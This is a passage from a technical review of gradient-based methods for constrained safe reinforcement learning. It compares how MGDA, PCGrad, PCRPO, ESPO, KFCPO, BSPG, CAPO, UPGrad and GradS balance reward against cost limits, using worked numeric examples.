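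At the point $(0,0.4)$, MGDA with exact gradients moves down at a rate of 0.8. Sampled gradients give four equally likely cases. If both samples are the upper version, MGDA moves up at 3.2, and if both are the lower version, it moves down at 4.8. In each of the two mixed cases, the upper version has the shorter gradient and receives 76% of the weight, so MGDA moves up at 1.29. On average, MGDA moves up at about 0.25, which increases both losses. By the same calculation, PCGrad moves up at about 0.09 on average.

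Zhou and colleagues prove that MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all fail to converge to a Pareto-optimal point on this problem. The example is contrived, and its result depends on the two losses drawing their versions separately. If both always drew the same version, MGDA's average move would be correct. Reward and cost gradients normally share a batch, so their errors are correlated in a way that matches neither case. But Zhou and colleagues also observed the failure with ordinary Gaussian noise.

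### Corrections for the bias

Zhou and colleagues' correction averages the weights over time:

$$\lambda_k=\alpha_k\lambda_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\hat\lambda_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the pair of weights at update $k$, and $\hat\lambda_k$ is the pair computed from the current batch. The momentum $\alpha_k$ starts at zero and approaches 1, so the weights become nearly fixed late in training. This weakens their correlation with any one batch, and the method then converges to a Pareto-stationary point. On a task of recognising two overlapping digits, reducing the batch size from 8 to 2 raised MGDA's losses from 0.44 and 0.54 to 0.71 and 0.81. With averaged weights, the losses rose only from 0.24 and 0.35 to 0.28 and 0.40.

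Weights can be stable and still be wrong. In the rare-cost example, PCGrad gives reward and cost weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on batches without costs, and 1 and 0.75 on the others. The average weights are 0.75 and 0.625, which give a multiplier of 0.625/0.75, or about 0.83. This is below the range of 1 to 2, so the update would raise cost. Convergence to a Pareto-stationary point doesn't rule this out, because almost any fixed weights lead to such a point.

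It is safer to average the gradients before computing the weights. Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, do this in MoCo (multi-objective gradient with correction), which keeps a running estimate $y$ of each gradient:

$$y\leftarrow y-\beta(y-\hat g).$$

MoCo uses these estimates both to compute the weights and to form the update. In the rare-cost example, a long enough average recovers $(-1,1)$ and therefore the right weights. On a two-parameter problem with Gaussian noise, MoCo reached the Pareto-optimal set from every starting point tested, while PCGrad, CAGrad and the stochastic version of MGDA failed from some of them. For each objective, MoCo needs an extra vector with as many entries as the policy has parameters, and old gradients become misleading if the policy changes quickly.

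A third correction, MoDo, uses two independent batches when it updates the weights. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that MoDo does not need the assumption, used in the analyses of the other two, that the objectives have bounded values. A simple version for safe learning would compute weights from one half of the episodes and apply them to gradients from the other half. This would remove the correlation, but the average weights could still be wrong, as they were for PCGrad above.

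Larger batches reduce the noise that causes the bias. The 2019 analysis of MGDA relied on batches that grow throughout training, but Fernando and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning this requires more and more episodes per update, which may be infeasible. If the batch started at one episode and grew by one with each update, the first 1,000 updates would need about 500,000 episodes.

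Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, proves that with linearly growing batches, MGDA's squared distance from Pareto stationarity shrinks roughly as $1/T$ after $T$ updates, compared with an earlier bound of $1/T^{1/4}$. The proof, whose initial strategy came from ChatGPT, relies on the fact that noise disturbs the length of MGDA's vector less than its direction. But $T$ such updates use about $T^2/2$ samples, so the squared distance shrinks only as roughly one over the square root of the number of samples. Chen shows that a variant of MoCo achieves the same rate per sample with constant batches, and that a variant of its successor, MoCo+, achieves a better rate.

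*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) examines when MGDA's direction is most sensitive to errors in the gradients. A small error changes the direction proportionately if the gradients are well separated, but the change can be as large as the square root of the error if they are not. The paper's method, MoRe, therefore switches to fixed weights when $\tfrac12\lVert\hat g_1-\hat g_2\rVert^2$ falls below a threshold.

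With two objectives, this happens when the gradients are nearly equal. Conflicting gradients are far apart unless both are short, and in the running example the quantity is 5. MoRe's switch would therefore rarely affect the updates that matter most here. CCPO's fallback for nearly opposed gradients addresses a different problem.

### Pareto stationarity and the cost limit

Most of these guarantees end at a Pareto-stationary point. With two objectives, that means a policy for which some $w$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

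$$wg_r+(1-w)g_c=0.$$

Reaching a Pareto-stationary point is useful because anywhere else the policy could still gain reward and reduce cost together. Pareto stationarity is weaker than Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Sener and Koltun note that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the reverse may not hold. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that even a Pareto-optimal solution may be unacceptable on a critical task.

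A CMDP requires more. Under the usual regularity conditions, its best policy satisfies

$$g_r+\lambda g_c=0,\qquad\lambda\ge0,\qquad J_c\le d,\qquad\lambda(J_c-d)=0.$$

The first two conditions resemble Pareto stationarity, and the third is the cost limit. The last condition requires $\lambda$ to be zero whenever cost is strictly below the limit, so the cost-reducing gradient should then have no influence. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* gives this condition as the reason COX-Q checks for conflict only where predicted cost is above the limit. Fan and colleagues likewise treat gradient conflict as a problem for policies near an active constraint.

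Rules that ignore the cost limit give up reward when the cost is below the limit and reduce the cost less than they could when it is above. If the walking robot has a cost of 10 against a limit of 25, a step of length 0.1 along $g_r$ raises reward by 0.2. PCGrad raises it by 0.089, CCPO by 0.077 and MGDA by 0.063, so all three give up more than half the possible gain to reduce a cost that was already acceptable. If the cost is 40, which is above the limit, a step along $g_c$ lowers it by 0.141, while these rules lower it by at most 0.063.

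Even when cost is exactly at the limit, the update does not need to improve both objectives. The projected reward gradient alone, $g_r^+$, increases reward fastest without raising cost. It corresponds to the lower end of the range of multipliers and raises reward by 0.141 in the running example. PCGrad, CCPO and MGDA all choose a point inside the range, so they keep pushing cost below the limit.

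The difference between an objective and a limit also affects which policies count as good. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats safety constraints separately from its several rewards, and points out that a policy can be Pareto optimal among the safe policies even if an unsafe one dominates it. For example, a reckless robot may be both faster and more energy-efficient than every safe robot. Finding the Pareto-optimal policies first and then discarding the unsafe ones could therefore eliminate every candidate and miss the best safe robot.

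## Deciding when to blend and when to follow one gradient

The angle between the reward and cost gradients doesn't show whether a policy is safe. In the running example, PCGrad, MGDA and CCPO make the same update whether the robot's cost is 10, 24.9 or 40, with a limit of 25. Fan and colleagues make this objection to the earlier gradient methods. Two policies with similar gradients can have very different amounts of cost budget left, so gradients alone aren't enough to decide whether cost should rise or fall, or by how much.

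A usable method therefore also needs a rule based on cost. The exception is a limit of zero, where less cost is always better, and Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for that case. The rules differ mainly in how the implied multiplier, the weight on $g_c$ relative to $g_r$, changes with cost. CRPO's multiplier jumps from zero to infinity at the limit, and later methods are designed to make the change less abrupt.

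### PCRPO's soft switching

Gu and colleagues replace CRPO's single switching point with a slack zone, and call the result soft switching. An upper slack $h^+\ge0$ and a lower slack $h^-\le0$ set the edges of the zone:

```
inputs: limit d, upper slack h+, lower slack h-, weights x_r + x_c = 1

for each update:
    run the policy and estimate its cost J_c
    if J_c > d + h+:
        v = g_c                          (cost step)
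    else if J_c < d + h-:
        v = g_r                          (reward step)
    else if g_r · g_c < 0:
        v = x_r * (g_r projected off g_c) + x_c * (g_c projected off g_r)
    else:
        v = x_r * g_r + x_c * g_c
    update the policy along v
    optionally shrink h+ and h- towards zero
```

With a cost limit of 40 and a slack of 20 on either side, the algorithm takes a cost step when the cost is above 60, a blended step when it is between 20 and 60, and a reward step when it is below 20. It uses the angle between the two gradients only in that middle range.

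The blended step doesn't depend on the cost limit. With exact gradients and positive weights, every small step inside the zone lowers cost, whether or not the gradients conflict, unless they are exactly opposed. A policy that enters at a cost of 55 therefore drifts down past the limit of 40 until it reaches 20, where the reward step takes over and pushes cost back up. The zone has moved the switching point from the limit to the zone's lower edge, so the policy leaves half its budget unused. If the gradients become exactly opposed on the way down, the blended update is zero and the policy stops where it is, which could be at 50, above the limit.

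The settings for ESPO (efficient safe policy optimization), a successor that keeps PCRPO's zone, show how much the slack varies from task to task. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, list these values:

| Task | Limit | Blend zone | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 25 | 16 to 34 | Cost settles near 16 |
| Humanoid standing up | 1,400 | 1,400 to 1,700 | Training stalls up to 300 over the limit |
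| Walker | 40 | 40 and above | No pure cost step, however high the cost |
| Reacher | 40 | 40 and below | No pure reward step, however low the cost |

A zone that begins at the limit avoids the drift below it, but the policy will sometimes overshoot because it takes full reward steps right up to the limit.

Shrinking the slack is a compromise, since a wide zone early in training gives way to a narrow one later. ESPO's pseudocode does this with

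$$h^+\leftarrow h^+-\frac{h^+}{T},$$

where $T$ is the total number of updates, and it treats $h^-$ the same way. Read literally, the rule multiplies the slack by $1-1/T$ each time, so after all $T$ updates about 37% of it remains. A zone of 20 to 60 would end at about 33 to 47. Subtracting a fixed $1/T$ of the original slack would bring it to zero.

How fast to shrink the zone depends partly on noise. ESPO's default batch on several tasks is 16,000 steps, or 16 full episodes. If cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the batch average has a standard error of 5. A zone that extends only 2 or 3 units from the limit would then have little effect, because sampling noise would often move the estimate from one side of the zone to the other. A zone that stays wide can reduce reward, because its lower edge acts as a safety margin. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate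 Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), which analyses margins that decay during training, finds that a larger margin reduces violations but also reward.

### KFCPO's smooth weights

Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, object that PCRPO uses the same blend throughout the zone, however close the policy is to the limit, and that the slack sizes are extra settings to tune. Their method computes the weights from the average cost per episode:

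$$w_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(J_c-md)}},\qquad w_r=1-w_c.$$

Here $m$, between 0 and 1, places the centre of the transition below the limit, and $k$ sets how sharp the transition is. With a limit of 25, $m=0.8$ and $k=0.5$, the centre is at 20. The weight on cost is 0.7% at a cost of 10, 50% at 20, 92% at 24.9 and 99% at 30.

When the gradients conflict, KFCPO projects only the cost-reducing gradient:

$$v=w_r\,g_r+w_c\,g_c^+.$$

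This is the one-sided update that the PCRPO paper misidentified as PCGrad. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that it can still raise cost, but argue that this is harmless because the reward weight is small unless the policy is well inside the limit.

That argument holds for moderate conflict. In the running example, $g_c^+=(0,1)$, and the update lowers cost once $w_c$ exceeds two thirds, which happens at a cost of 21.4 with the settings above. Below that point cost rises, so the policy would settle there, a little inside the limit, as intended.

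The trouble comes when the gradients are nearly opposed, as they should be at the best policy. The point where cost stops rising is

$$J_c=md+\frac1k\ln\frac{\rho\,|\cos\psi|}{\sin^2\psi},$$

where $\rho$ is the norm ratio and $\psi$ the angle. At 170 degrees, with the same norm ratio as before, it is 27.7, which is over the limit. At 180 degrees the projected cost gradient is zero and only $w_rg_r$ remains, so the update raises cost at every cost level. A tiny $w_r$ offers limited protection, because KFCPO then rescales the update towards a fixed KL size. If the update is a hundredth as long, the scaling factor is a hundred times as large, unless it reaches a cap. An implementer could avoid this by projecting the reward gradient instead whenever cost is over the limit.

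Two other parts of KFCPO keep the steps small. It approximates the Fisher matrix one network layer at a time using K-FAC, so inverting the matrix takes little computation. It also measures the KL divergence from the previous policy after each minibatch step and undoes the step if the divergence is above a threshold. Lim and Yoo set the threshold between 0.005 and 0.01, about half the usual value.

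The printed pseudocode defines $g_r$ as the gradient of the return but subtracts the update from the parameters, so code that followed it exactly would minimise reward. The formulas work if $g_r$ is instead the gradient of a loss, such as the negative return.

KFCPO still requires tuning, since $m$ and $k$ serve much the same purpose as the two slacks. The weight on cost goes from 12% to 88% over a band of width $4/k$, or 8 units of cost in the example. If a developer records costs in units ten times as large, $k$ must change too.

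The same idea can smooth a learned multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the multiplier's usual objective with one whose single solution varies continuously. Its multiplier can start to rise in response to the costs of recent trajectories while the policy is still within the limit.

### BSPG and the whole cost budget

Fan and colleagues propose boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG) to bring the policy's cost directly to the limit. They justify this with their theorem, described in the first section, that the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit when maximising reward alone would exceed it. The theorem covers finite CMDPs and policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and it assumes that at least one such policy keeps its cost within the limit.

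The proof mixes two policies by taking a weighted average of how often each visits a state and takes an action there. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and each such mixture can be produced by a single policy. Suppose that the supposed best policy had a reward of 100 and a cost of 20, against a limit of 25, while the policy that maximises reward and ignores cost had a reward of 300 and a cost of 120. A mixture of 95% the first policy and 5% the second would have a reward of 110 and a cost of 25. The mixture meets the limit and has a higher reward than the first policy, so the first policy wasn't the best.

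The result extends to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one overall. It also doesn't cover local optima, where training may stop.

BSPG's update, converted to the sign convention used here, is

$$v=g_r^++\beta\,\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert+\varepsilon},\qquad\delta=J_c-d,$$

with $\beta$ a positive setting and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first term is the reward gradient projected off the cost gradient, which BSPG uses at every angle, conflict or not. It leaves cost unchanged to first order. The second term points towards lower cost when the residual $\delta$ is positive and towards higher cost when it is negative.

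In the running example $g_r^+=(1,1)$ and the unit vector along $g_c$ is $(-0.71,0.71)$. Take $\beta=0.25$, a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 25. At a cost of 29 the residual is $+4$, and

$$v=(1,1)+(-0.71,0.71)=(0.29,1.71).$$

The step raises reward by 0.06 and lowers cost by 0.14. At a cost of 21 the residual is $-4$, the second term changes sign, and

$$v=(1,1)-(-0.71,0.71)=(1.71,0.29).$$

This step raises reward by 0.34 and cost by 0.14. In both cases cost moves about 3.5% of the way to the limit. That share is the step size times $\beta\lVert g_c\rVert$, so cost approaches the limit faster when its gradient is steep. If the share exceeds 100%, the policy overshoots the limit. Dividing by $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ instead would make the share the same however steep the gradient is.

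Fan and colleagues prove that the residual converges to zero from either side. The theorem assumes exact gradients and residuals, smooth objectives, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a cost gradient whose length never falls below some positive number. For a fixed number of updates $T$ and a suitable constant step size, the average squared residual is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$. If the policy also converges, it ends at a point where cost equals its limit and no direction that keeps cost unchanged raises reward to first order, though that point need not be a local maximum. These results do not cover the practical version, which uses PPO and sampled gradients.

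The weakness is that BSPG steers to the limit even when the best policy isn't there. Its implied multiplier is

$$\lambda=-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}+\frac{\beta\delta}{\lVert g_c\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

which can be negative. In the running example this happens below a cost of about 19.3. At a cost of 15 the update is $(2.77,-0.77)$, so the robot lengthens its stride but also holds its speed less evenly. The second change earns no reward and only increases cost.

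BSPG does worse when the same step can improve both reward and safety. Suppose $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(1,1)$, so the full reward step would also reduce cost. At a cost of 15, BSPG's update is $(-0.77,-2.77)$, which lowers reward by 0.15 and raises cost by 0.35. If the most rewarding policy had a cost of 10, BSPG would drive the robot away from it towards a cost of 25. The full-budget theorem assumes that this situation does not occur, but a developer rarely knows in advance whether the assumption holds.

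Fan and colleagues count the two-sided pull as an advantage over Lagrangian methods, whose multiplier stops responding once it reaches zero. But zero is the right multiplier when the policy should follow the reward gradient alone. An obvious fix is to replace $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\lambda)$, so that BSPG follows the plain reward gradient in both problem cases above and behaves as before near the limit. Their experiments don't include this variant.

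Their reason for wanting the pull still holds when the gradients conflict. To first order, moving straight towards higher cost uses some of the remaining budget and gains $-g_r\cdot g_c/\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ of reward per unit of cost, which is 1 in the running example. This rate depends on the gradients' norms and the angle between them, while the residual measures how much budget is left.

The practical version scales both gradients to a length of about 1 before combining them. The reward term then has a length of at most 1, while the term that pulls the cost towards its limit has a length of about $\beta|\delta|$. With $\beta=1$ and a residual of 10, the second term would dominate the reward term. BSPG therefore clips the residual, and $\beta$ times the clipping threshold is the number to tune. Like CCPO's inverse-norm weights, scaling also gives a very short, noisy cost gradient as much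 influence as a long one. This is most likely far below the limit, where costs are rare and the residual is large.

The other detail is the residual estimate, which starts from the cost critic's prediction at the start of each episode and adds a correction:

$$\hat\delta=\overline{V_c(s_0)}+\left(\bar c-\overline{V_c(s)}\right)-d.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the batch's mean discounted cost, and the final average covers every state the policy visited. Fan and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, because its averages cover different states. Suppose the critic is perfect, the true cost is 25 from the start of an episode, and the average prediction over all visited states is 15. If $\bar c$ is also measured from the start, the estimate is $25+(25-15)-25=10$, although the policy is exactly at the limit. Averaging the recorded future cost over the same visited states would remove this error.

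### ESPO's conflict-based batch sizes

ESPO keeps PCRPO's three modes and uses the angle for a further decision, how much experience to collect next. If $X$ is the default batch size, the next batch has

$$X_{\text{next}}=\begin{cases}X(1+\zeta^+)&\text{if the policy is in the slack zone and the gradients conflict,}\\X(1+\zeta^-)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\zeta^+\ge0$ and $-1<\zeta^-\le0$. The reasoning is that a conflicted update needs a careful balance and so more data, while an update that follows one gradient, or two that agree, needs less. On the hopper task $X$ is 20,000 steps, $\zeta^+=0.1$ and $\zeta^-=-0.4$, so batches have 22,000 or 12,000 steps. For the humanoid that learns to stand up, $\zeta^+$ is zero and $\zeta^-$ is $-0.5$. ESPO never collects more than the default there, and all the savings come from halving the other batches.

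Conflict between the gradients is an indirect reason to collect more data. Most adaptive methods enlarge the batch when the gradient estimates are noisy, and noise and conflict don't always occur together. A policy far below the cost limit may incur costs so rarely that its cost estimate is poor, yet ESPO gives it the small batch. Small batches also make the measured angle between the gradients less reliable.

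The ESPO paper is inconsistent about when to project. Its definition of the three modes correctly applies the projection when the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees, but its later summary of the algorithm and its pseudocode both swap the two equations. Code written from either would project the gradients only when they agree.

Gu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for ESPO that also covers PCRPO. For policies stored as tables, with $T$ updates and accurate enough cost estimates, both the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost are at most of order

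$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3T}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. CRPO has the same rate. The proof takes $h^-=0$, an upper slack that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, and a random choice among the policies from training. It therefore doesn't apply to the infinite slacks in the table above or to a final policy from a neural network.

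A second result, on oscillation, is that once the cost is no higher than $d+h^+$, ESPO can keep it there for the rest of training. This requires exact cost values, a small learning rate and weights that adapt as needed. In the proof, all the weight shifts to cost whenever the cost would otherwise rise above $d+h^+$, so the blended step effectively becomes CRPO's cost step.

The paper supports this with counts from the humanoid task. ESPO made 298 reward updates, 199 blended updates and only 3 cost updates, while CRPO made 178 reward updates and 322 cost updates. But the blend zone on that task begins at the limit, so ESPO's blended updates also came from policies over the limit. In total, 202 of ESPO's 500 updates started above the limit, compared with 322 of CRPO's, which is a smaller improvement than the drop from 322 to 3 cost updates suggests.

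The sample totals allow a rough estimate of how often the gradients conflicted. ESPO used 5.1 million steps over 500 updates, in batches of 8,000 or 16,000. If the totals and the counts describe the same run and the batch sizes stayed fixed, about 138 batches had 16,000 steps, equal to 69% of the 199 blended updates. ESPO also ignored safety for the first 40 updates, and if those used the larger batches, the share falls to 49%. Unrelated gradients would conflict about 50% of the time, so this is weak evidence of real conflict, but it comes from policies just above a positive cost limit, where direct measurements are missing.

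The argument that conflict-based batches save samples is weaker. The proof assumes that estimation error falls linearly with batch size, whereas sampling error normally falls as one over the square root of batch size. It also sets the weight on cost to zero and then requires projection to raise the weight on reward above 1, but under ESPO's update rule that weight would be exactly 1. The idea can still hold if both gradients have positive weight. Projection then increases the weight on each gradient in a conflicted update, so errors in those batches affect the update more and extra samples may be worthwhile.

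### CAPO's second-order check

All the rules so far react to the current cost. Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, a two-page student abstract at the AAAI conference, try to predict the effect of a reward step before taking it. When cost is over the limit, CAPO takes a cost step, as CRPO does. Otherwise it estimates how much the reward step would change cost, including curvature:

$$\Delta J_c\approx q+\tfrac12b,\qquad q=-g_r\cdot g_c,\qquad b=g_r^\top Hg_r,$$

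where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. If the result is positive, CAPO multiplies the reward gradient by $\min(-2q/b,\,1)$, which is meant to make the predicted change zero.

Looking ahead makes sense, because a gradient that seems safe can raise cost over a long enough step. But the formula handles only that case:

| Slope $q$ | Curvature $b$ | Factor | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
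| −2 | 8 | 0.5 | Shorter step, cost unchanged |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | Reversed step, reward falls |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | Full step, cost rises |

In the last two rows the gradients conflict, so any short enough forward step along $g_r$ raises cost. Scaling $g_r$ can only change the step's length or reverse its direction. CAPO as printed therefore either lowers reward or leaves the conflict unresolved.

The check also ignores the limit and the learning rate. It triggers on any predicted rise in cost, even from 10 to 11 under a limit of 25, and it evaluates a full step of $g_r$ when the policy will move only $\alpha g_r$. A more useful test would ask for the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies

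$$J_c+\alpha q+\tfrac12\alpha^2b\le d.$$

With a cost of 24.9, a limit of 25, $q=2$ and $b=4$, the step size is 0.048. This step would bring the cost to the limit, whereas the usual step of 0.1 would exceed it. Liu and colleagues tested CAPO on one navigation task, where it had both lower cost and lower reward than CPO.

### Comparing the rules

We can compare most of these rules by their implied multiplier. The table uses the running example with a limit of 25. A multiplier of 1 leaves cost unchanged, and one between 1 and 2 improves both objectives. PCRPO uses equal weights and a slack of 9 on either side of the limit, while KFCPO and BSPG use the same settings as above.

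| Cost | CRPO | PCRPO | KFCPO | BSPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1.65 |
| 24.9 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| 40 | ∞ | ∞ | 2.00 | 3.65 |

At a cost of 24.9, PCRPO and KFCPO already give up reward to reduce the cost, even though it meets the limit, while BSPG holds the cost almost steady. At a cost of 40, KFCPO's multiplier stops at 2 because its projection never gives up reward, so KFCPO recovers more slowly than a pure cost step would.

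ESPO's updates match PCRPO's, and CAPO's depend on curvature. The next table includes both.

| Method | Signal | When unsafe | Settings to tune | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | Cost against the limit | Cost step | Tolerance | Near-optimal reward and cost for tabular policies | Flips back and forth at the limit |
| PCRPO | Cost against the slack zone, then angle | Blend inside the zone, cost step above it | Two slacks, their decay, blend weights | CRPO's rate, if the slack shrinks with $T$ | Settles at the lower edge or stalls in the zone |
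| ESPO | As PCRPO, with the angle also setting batch size | As PCRPO | PCRPO's, plus $\zeta^+$ and $\zeta^-$ | As PCRPO | Noisy angles choose the batch size |
| KFCPO | Average episode cost, then angle | Mostly the projected cost gradient | $m$, $k$, KL threshold | None for cost | Raises cost when the gradients are nearly opposed |
| BSPG | Signed residual | Adds cost reduction in proportion to the residual | $\beta$, residual clip | Cost converges to the limit with exact gradients | Raises cost needlessly when the limit is loose |
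| CAPO | Cost against the limit, then slope and curvature | Cost step | None beyond the learning rate | None | Reverses the reward step or lets cost rise |

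## Handling several constraints at once

Most real controllers have several costs to limit. A self-driving car must avoid collisions, stay in its lane and keep up with traffic. Each cost $i$ has its own expected value $J_i$, limit $d_i$ and cost-reducing direction $g_i$, and the costs can conflict with each other as well as with the reward. PCGrad's guarantee for a small step holds only for two gradients, so it does not cover this case.

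### Duplicate and opposing costs

Adding the gradients of two similar costs counts almost the same direction twice. This happens with a speed cost and a boundary cost if a robot that drives too fast also tends to cross the boundary. In the running example, with $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_1=(-1,1)$ for the speed cost, PCGrad's projected sum is $(1,2)$. If a developer adds an exact copy of the speed cost, the sum becomes $(1,3)$. For a step of length 0.1, the reward gain falls from 0.089 to 0.063 and the reduction in cost grows from 0.045 to 0.063, even though the problem hasn't changed.

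Duplicate costs cause fewer problems with Lagrange multipliers. The multipliers of two identical costs rise and fall together, so their total changes twice as fast as a single multiplier would. Early in training, this is equivalent to doubling the multiplier's learning rate, which makes overshoot more likely. Near the end, it makes no difference because the total can still settle at the right value.

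Costs can also oppose each other. If a car has both a minimum and a maximum speed, driving faster helps it meet the minimum but makes the maximum harder to meet. Both limits may still be easy to meet, since there is usually a range of speeds between them. Whether the conflict matters depends on how close each cost is to its limit.

### Pairwise projection with three gradients

With more than two gradients, PCGrad projects each one against all the others, one at a time. Yu and colleagues randomize the order, which matters because each projection can undo an earlier one.

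Suppose that the walking robot has a second cost, motor strain, which rises with a longer stride and with a steadier speed. The three directions are

$$g_r=(2,0),\qquad g_1=(-1,1),\qquad g_2=(-1,-1).$$

The two cost-reducing directions are at right angles, and the reward gradient is 135 degrees from each. The three vectors add to zero, so the policy is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves all three objectives. With two gradients this happens only when they are exactly opposed or one is zero, but with three it can happen at moderate angles.

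The right update here is zero if every objective must be protected. PCGrad projects $g_r$ to zero in either order, but what happens to the other two depends on whether it compares them with $g_r$ first or last:

| Speed gradient meets $g_r$ | Strain gradient meets $g_r$ | Sum | Reward per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| First | Last | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 |
| Last | First | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
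| Last | Last | (0, 0) | 0 |

Three of the four orders lower the reward. The implied multipliers are now random. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* proves this for PCGrad with more than two tasks.

PCGrad can also harm an objective when a step that improves all of them exists. Hu and colleagues give the example

$$(1,\sqrt3,z),\qquad(-2,0,z),\qquad(1,-\sqrt3,z),$$

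with $z=0.1$. A step along $(0,0,1)$ improves all three objectives at a rate of 0.1. If PCGrad processes the gradients in the order listed and averages the results, the update worsens the first objective at a rate of 0.47 and improves the third at 0.51. Random ordering corrects this only on average. Of the eight possible combinations of orders, six worsen one of the objectives.

Liu and colleagues point out that PCGrad depends on random ordering to work well in practice, which they take as a hint that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. They also note that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse.

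Implementers should check whether the code computes each overlap from the original gradient or from the one already changed by earlier projections. Liu and colleagues' pseudocode updates the gradient after each projection and compares it with the other gradients in their original form. *One Policy, Many Styles* draws a separate random order for each gradient, but its printed formula computes every overlap from the original gradients, so the order has no effect. The formula also removes a duplicated conflict twice. With two copies of the speed cost, the projected reward gradient becomes $(0,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$, and following it no longer increases the reward.

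### Projecting against all the gradients together

The remedy is to replace each gradient with the nearest vector that opposes none of the others, then average the resulting vectors. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) calls this method UPGrad. For two gradients, it gives the same direction as PCGrad. In the running example with motor strain, it returns zero, and in Hu and colleagues' example, it moves along $(0,0,1)$.

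Finding the nearest vector sounds expensive for a network with many parameters, but the calculation needs only the inner products between the gradients. Let $G_{jk}=g_j\cdot g_k$, numbering all the gradients (reward included) from 1 to $m$. For gradient $i$, solve

$$\min_v\ v^\top G\,v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i\ge1,\ \ v_k\ge0\text{ for }k\ne i,$$

and use the solution as weights on the original gradients. With a reward and three costs, this is a quadratic program in four variables. The main expense is still the backward pass for each gradient, which PCGrad needs too.

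Quinton and Rey tested UPGrad on image classification, treating each of the 32 images in a batch as a separate objective. Test accuracy on the EuroSAT satellite images was 73.0% with UPGrad, 59.3% with PCGrad and 68.5% with a plain average. UPGrad beat PCGrad on five of six datasets and tied on the sixth, but it beat the plain average by more than half a percentage point only on EuroSAT. With many objectives, the conflicts PCGrad leaves unresolved can therefore lower accuracy substantially, but removing them doesn't necessarily improve on a plain average.

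Like PCGrad, UPGrad does not use the cost limits in its calculation. In safe learning, a cost far below its limit can therefore block an otherwise useful step, and each additional cost creates another way for this to happen.

### How GradS selects a constraint

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach. Their method, GradS, drops cost gradients that are too similar or too opposed to ones it has already kept. It calls two constraints redundant if the cosine between their gradients is at least $\kappa$, and conflicting if the cosine is at most $-\sigma$. With $N$ constraints, each update works as follows:

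1. Compute the gradient of every cost and shuffle the constraints.
2. Keep the first one.
3. Go through the rest in order. Keep a constraint only if its cosine with every constraint kept so far lies strictly between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$.
4. Pick one of the $n$ kept constraints at random, each with equal probability.
5. Multiply its gradient by its Lagrange multiplier and by $n/N$, and add the result to the reward gradient.

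The update is therefore

$$v=g_r+\frac nN\,\lambda_i\,g_i,$$

where $i$ is the constraint picked in step 4. GradS resolves conflicts only among the constraints. It never compares a cost gradient with the reward gradient, and leaves that trade-off to the multiplier.

The paper illustrates the method with a car that has costs for leaving its lane, colliding and driving too slowly. For the policy in the example, the lane and collision costs are redundant, while the lane and minimum-speed costs conflict. If the collision and minimum-speed costs also conflict strongly enough, each update keeps only the constraint that comes first after the shuffle. On average, one update in three reduces the lane cost, one reduces the collision cost, and one reduces the minimum-speed cost. The minimum-speed update makes the other two costs worse.

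A short calculation gives the average effect. If GradS keeps constraint $i$, it picks that constraint with probability $1/n$ and gives it weight $n/N$, so the average weight is

$$\frac{P(\text{GradS keeps }i)}{N}.$$

In the driving example, this is 1/9 for each constraint, compared with 1 in an ordinary Lagrangian method that sums all the costs. The multipliers would have to be nine times as large to have the same average effect.

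Yao and colleagues acknowledge that redundant and conflicting constraints are not a problem in principle, and that averaging their gradients should lead to the best policy. They argue for dropping some constraints because of the problems they cause during training. Redundant constraints make the policy too cautious, and conflicting ones can trap it near its starting point because their gradients pull it back whenever it explores.

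Dropping a constraint's gradient is easier to justify when it is redundant than when it conflicts with the one kept. If two cost gradients have a cosine of 0.9, a descent step along one reduces the other cost by 90% as much as an equally long step along its own gradient would. If the cosine is −0.9, the step increases the other cost by that amount. GradS relies on a later update to address the dropped constraint.

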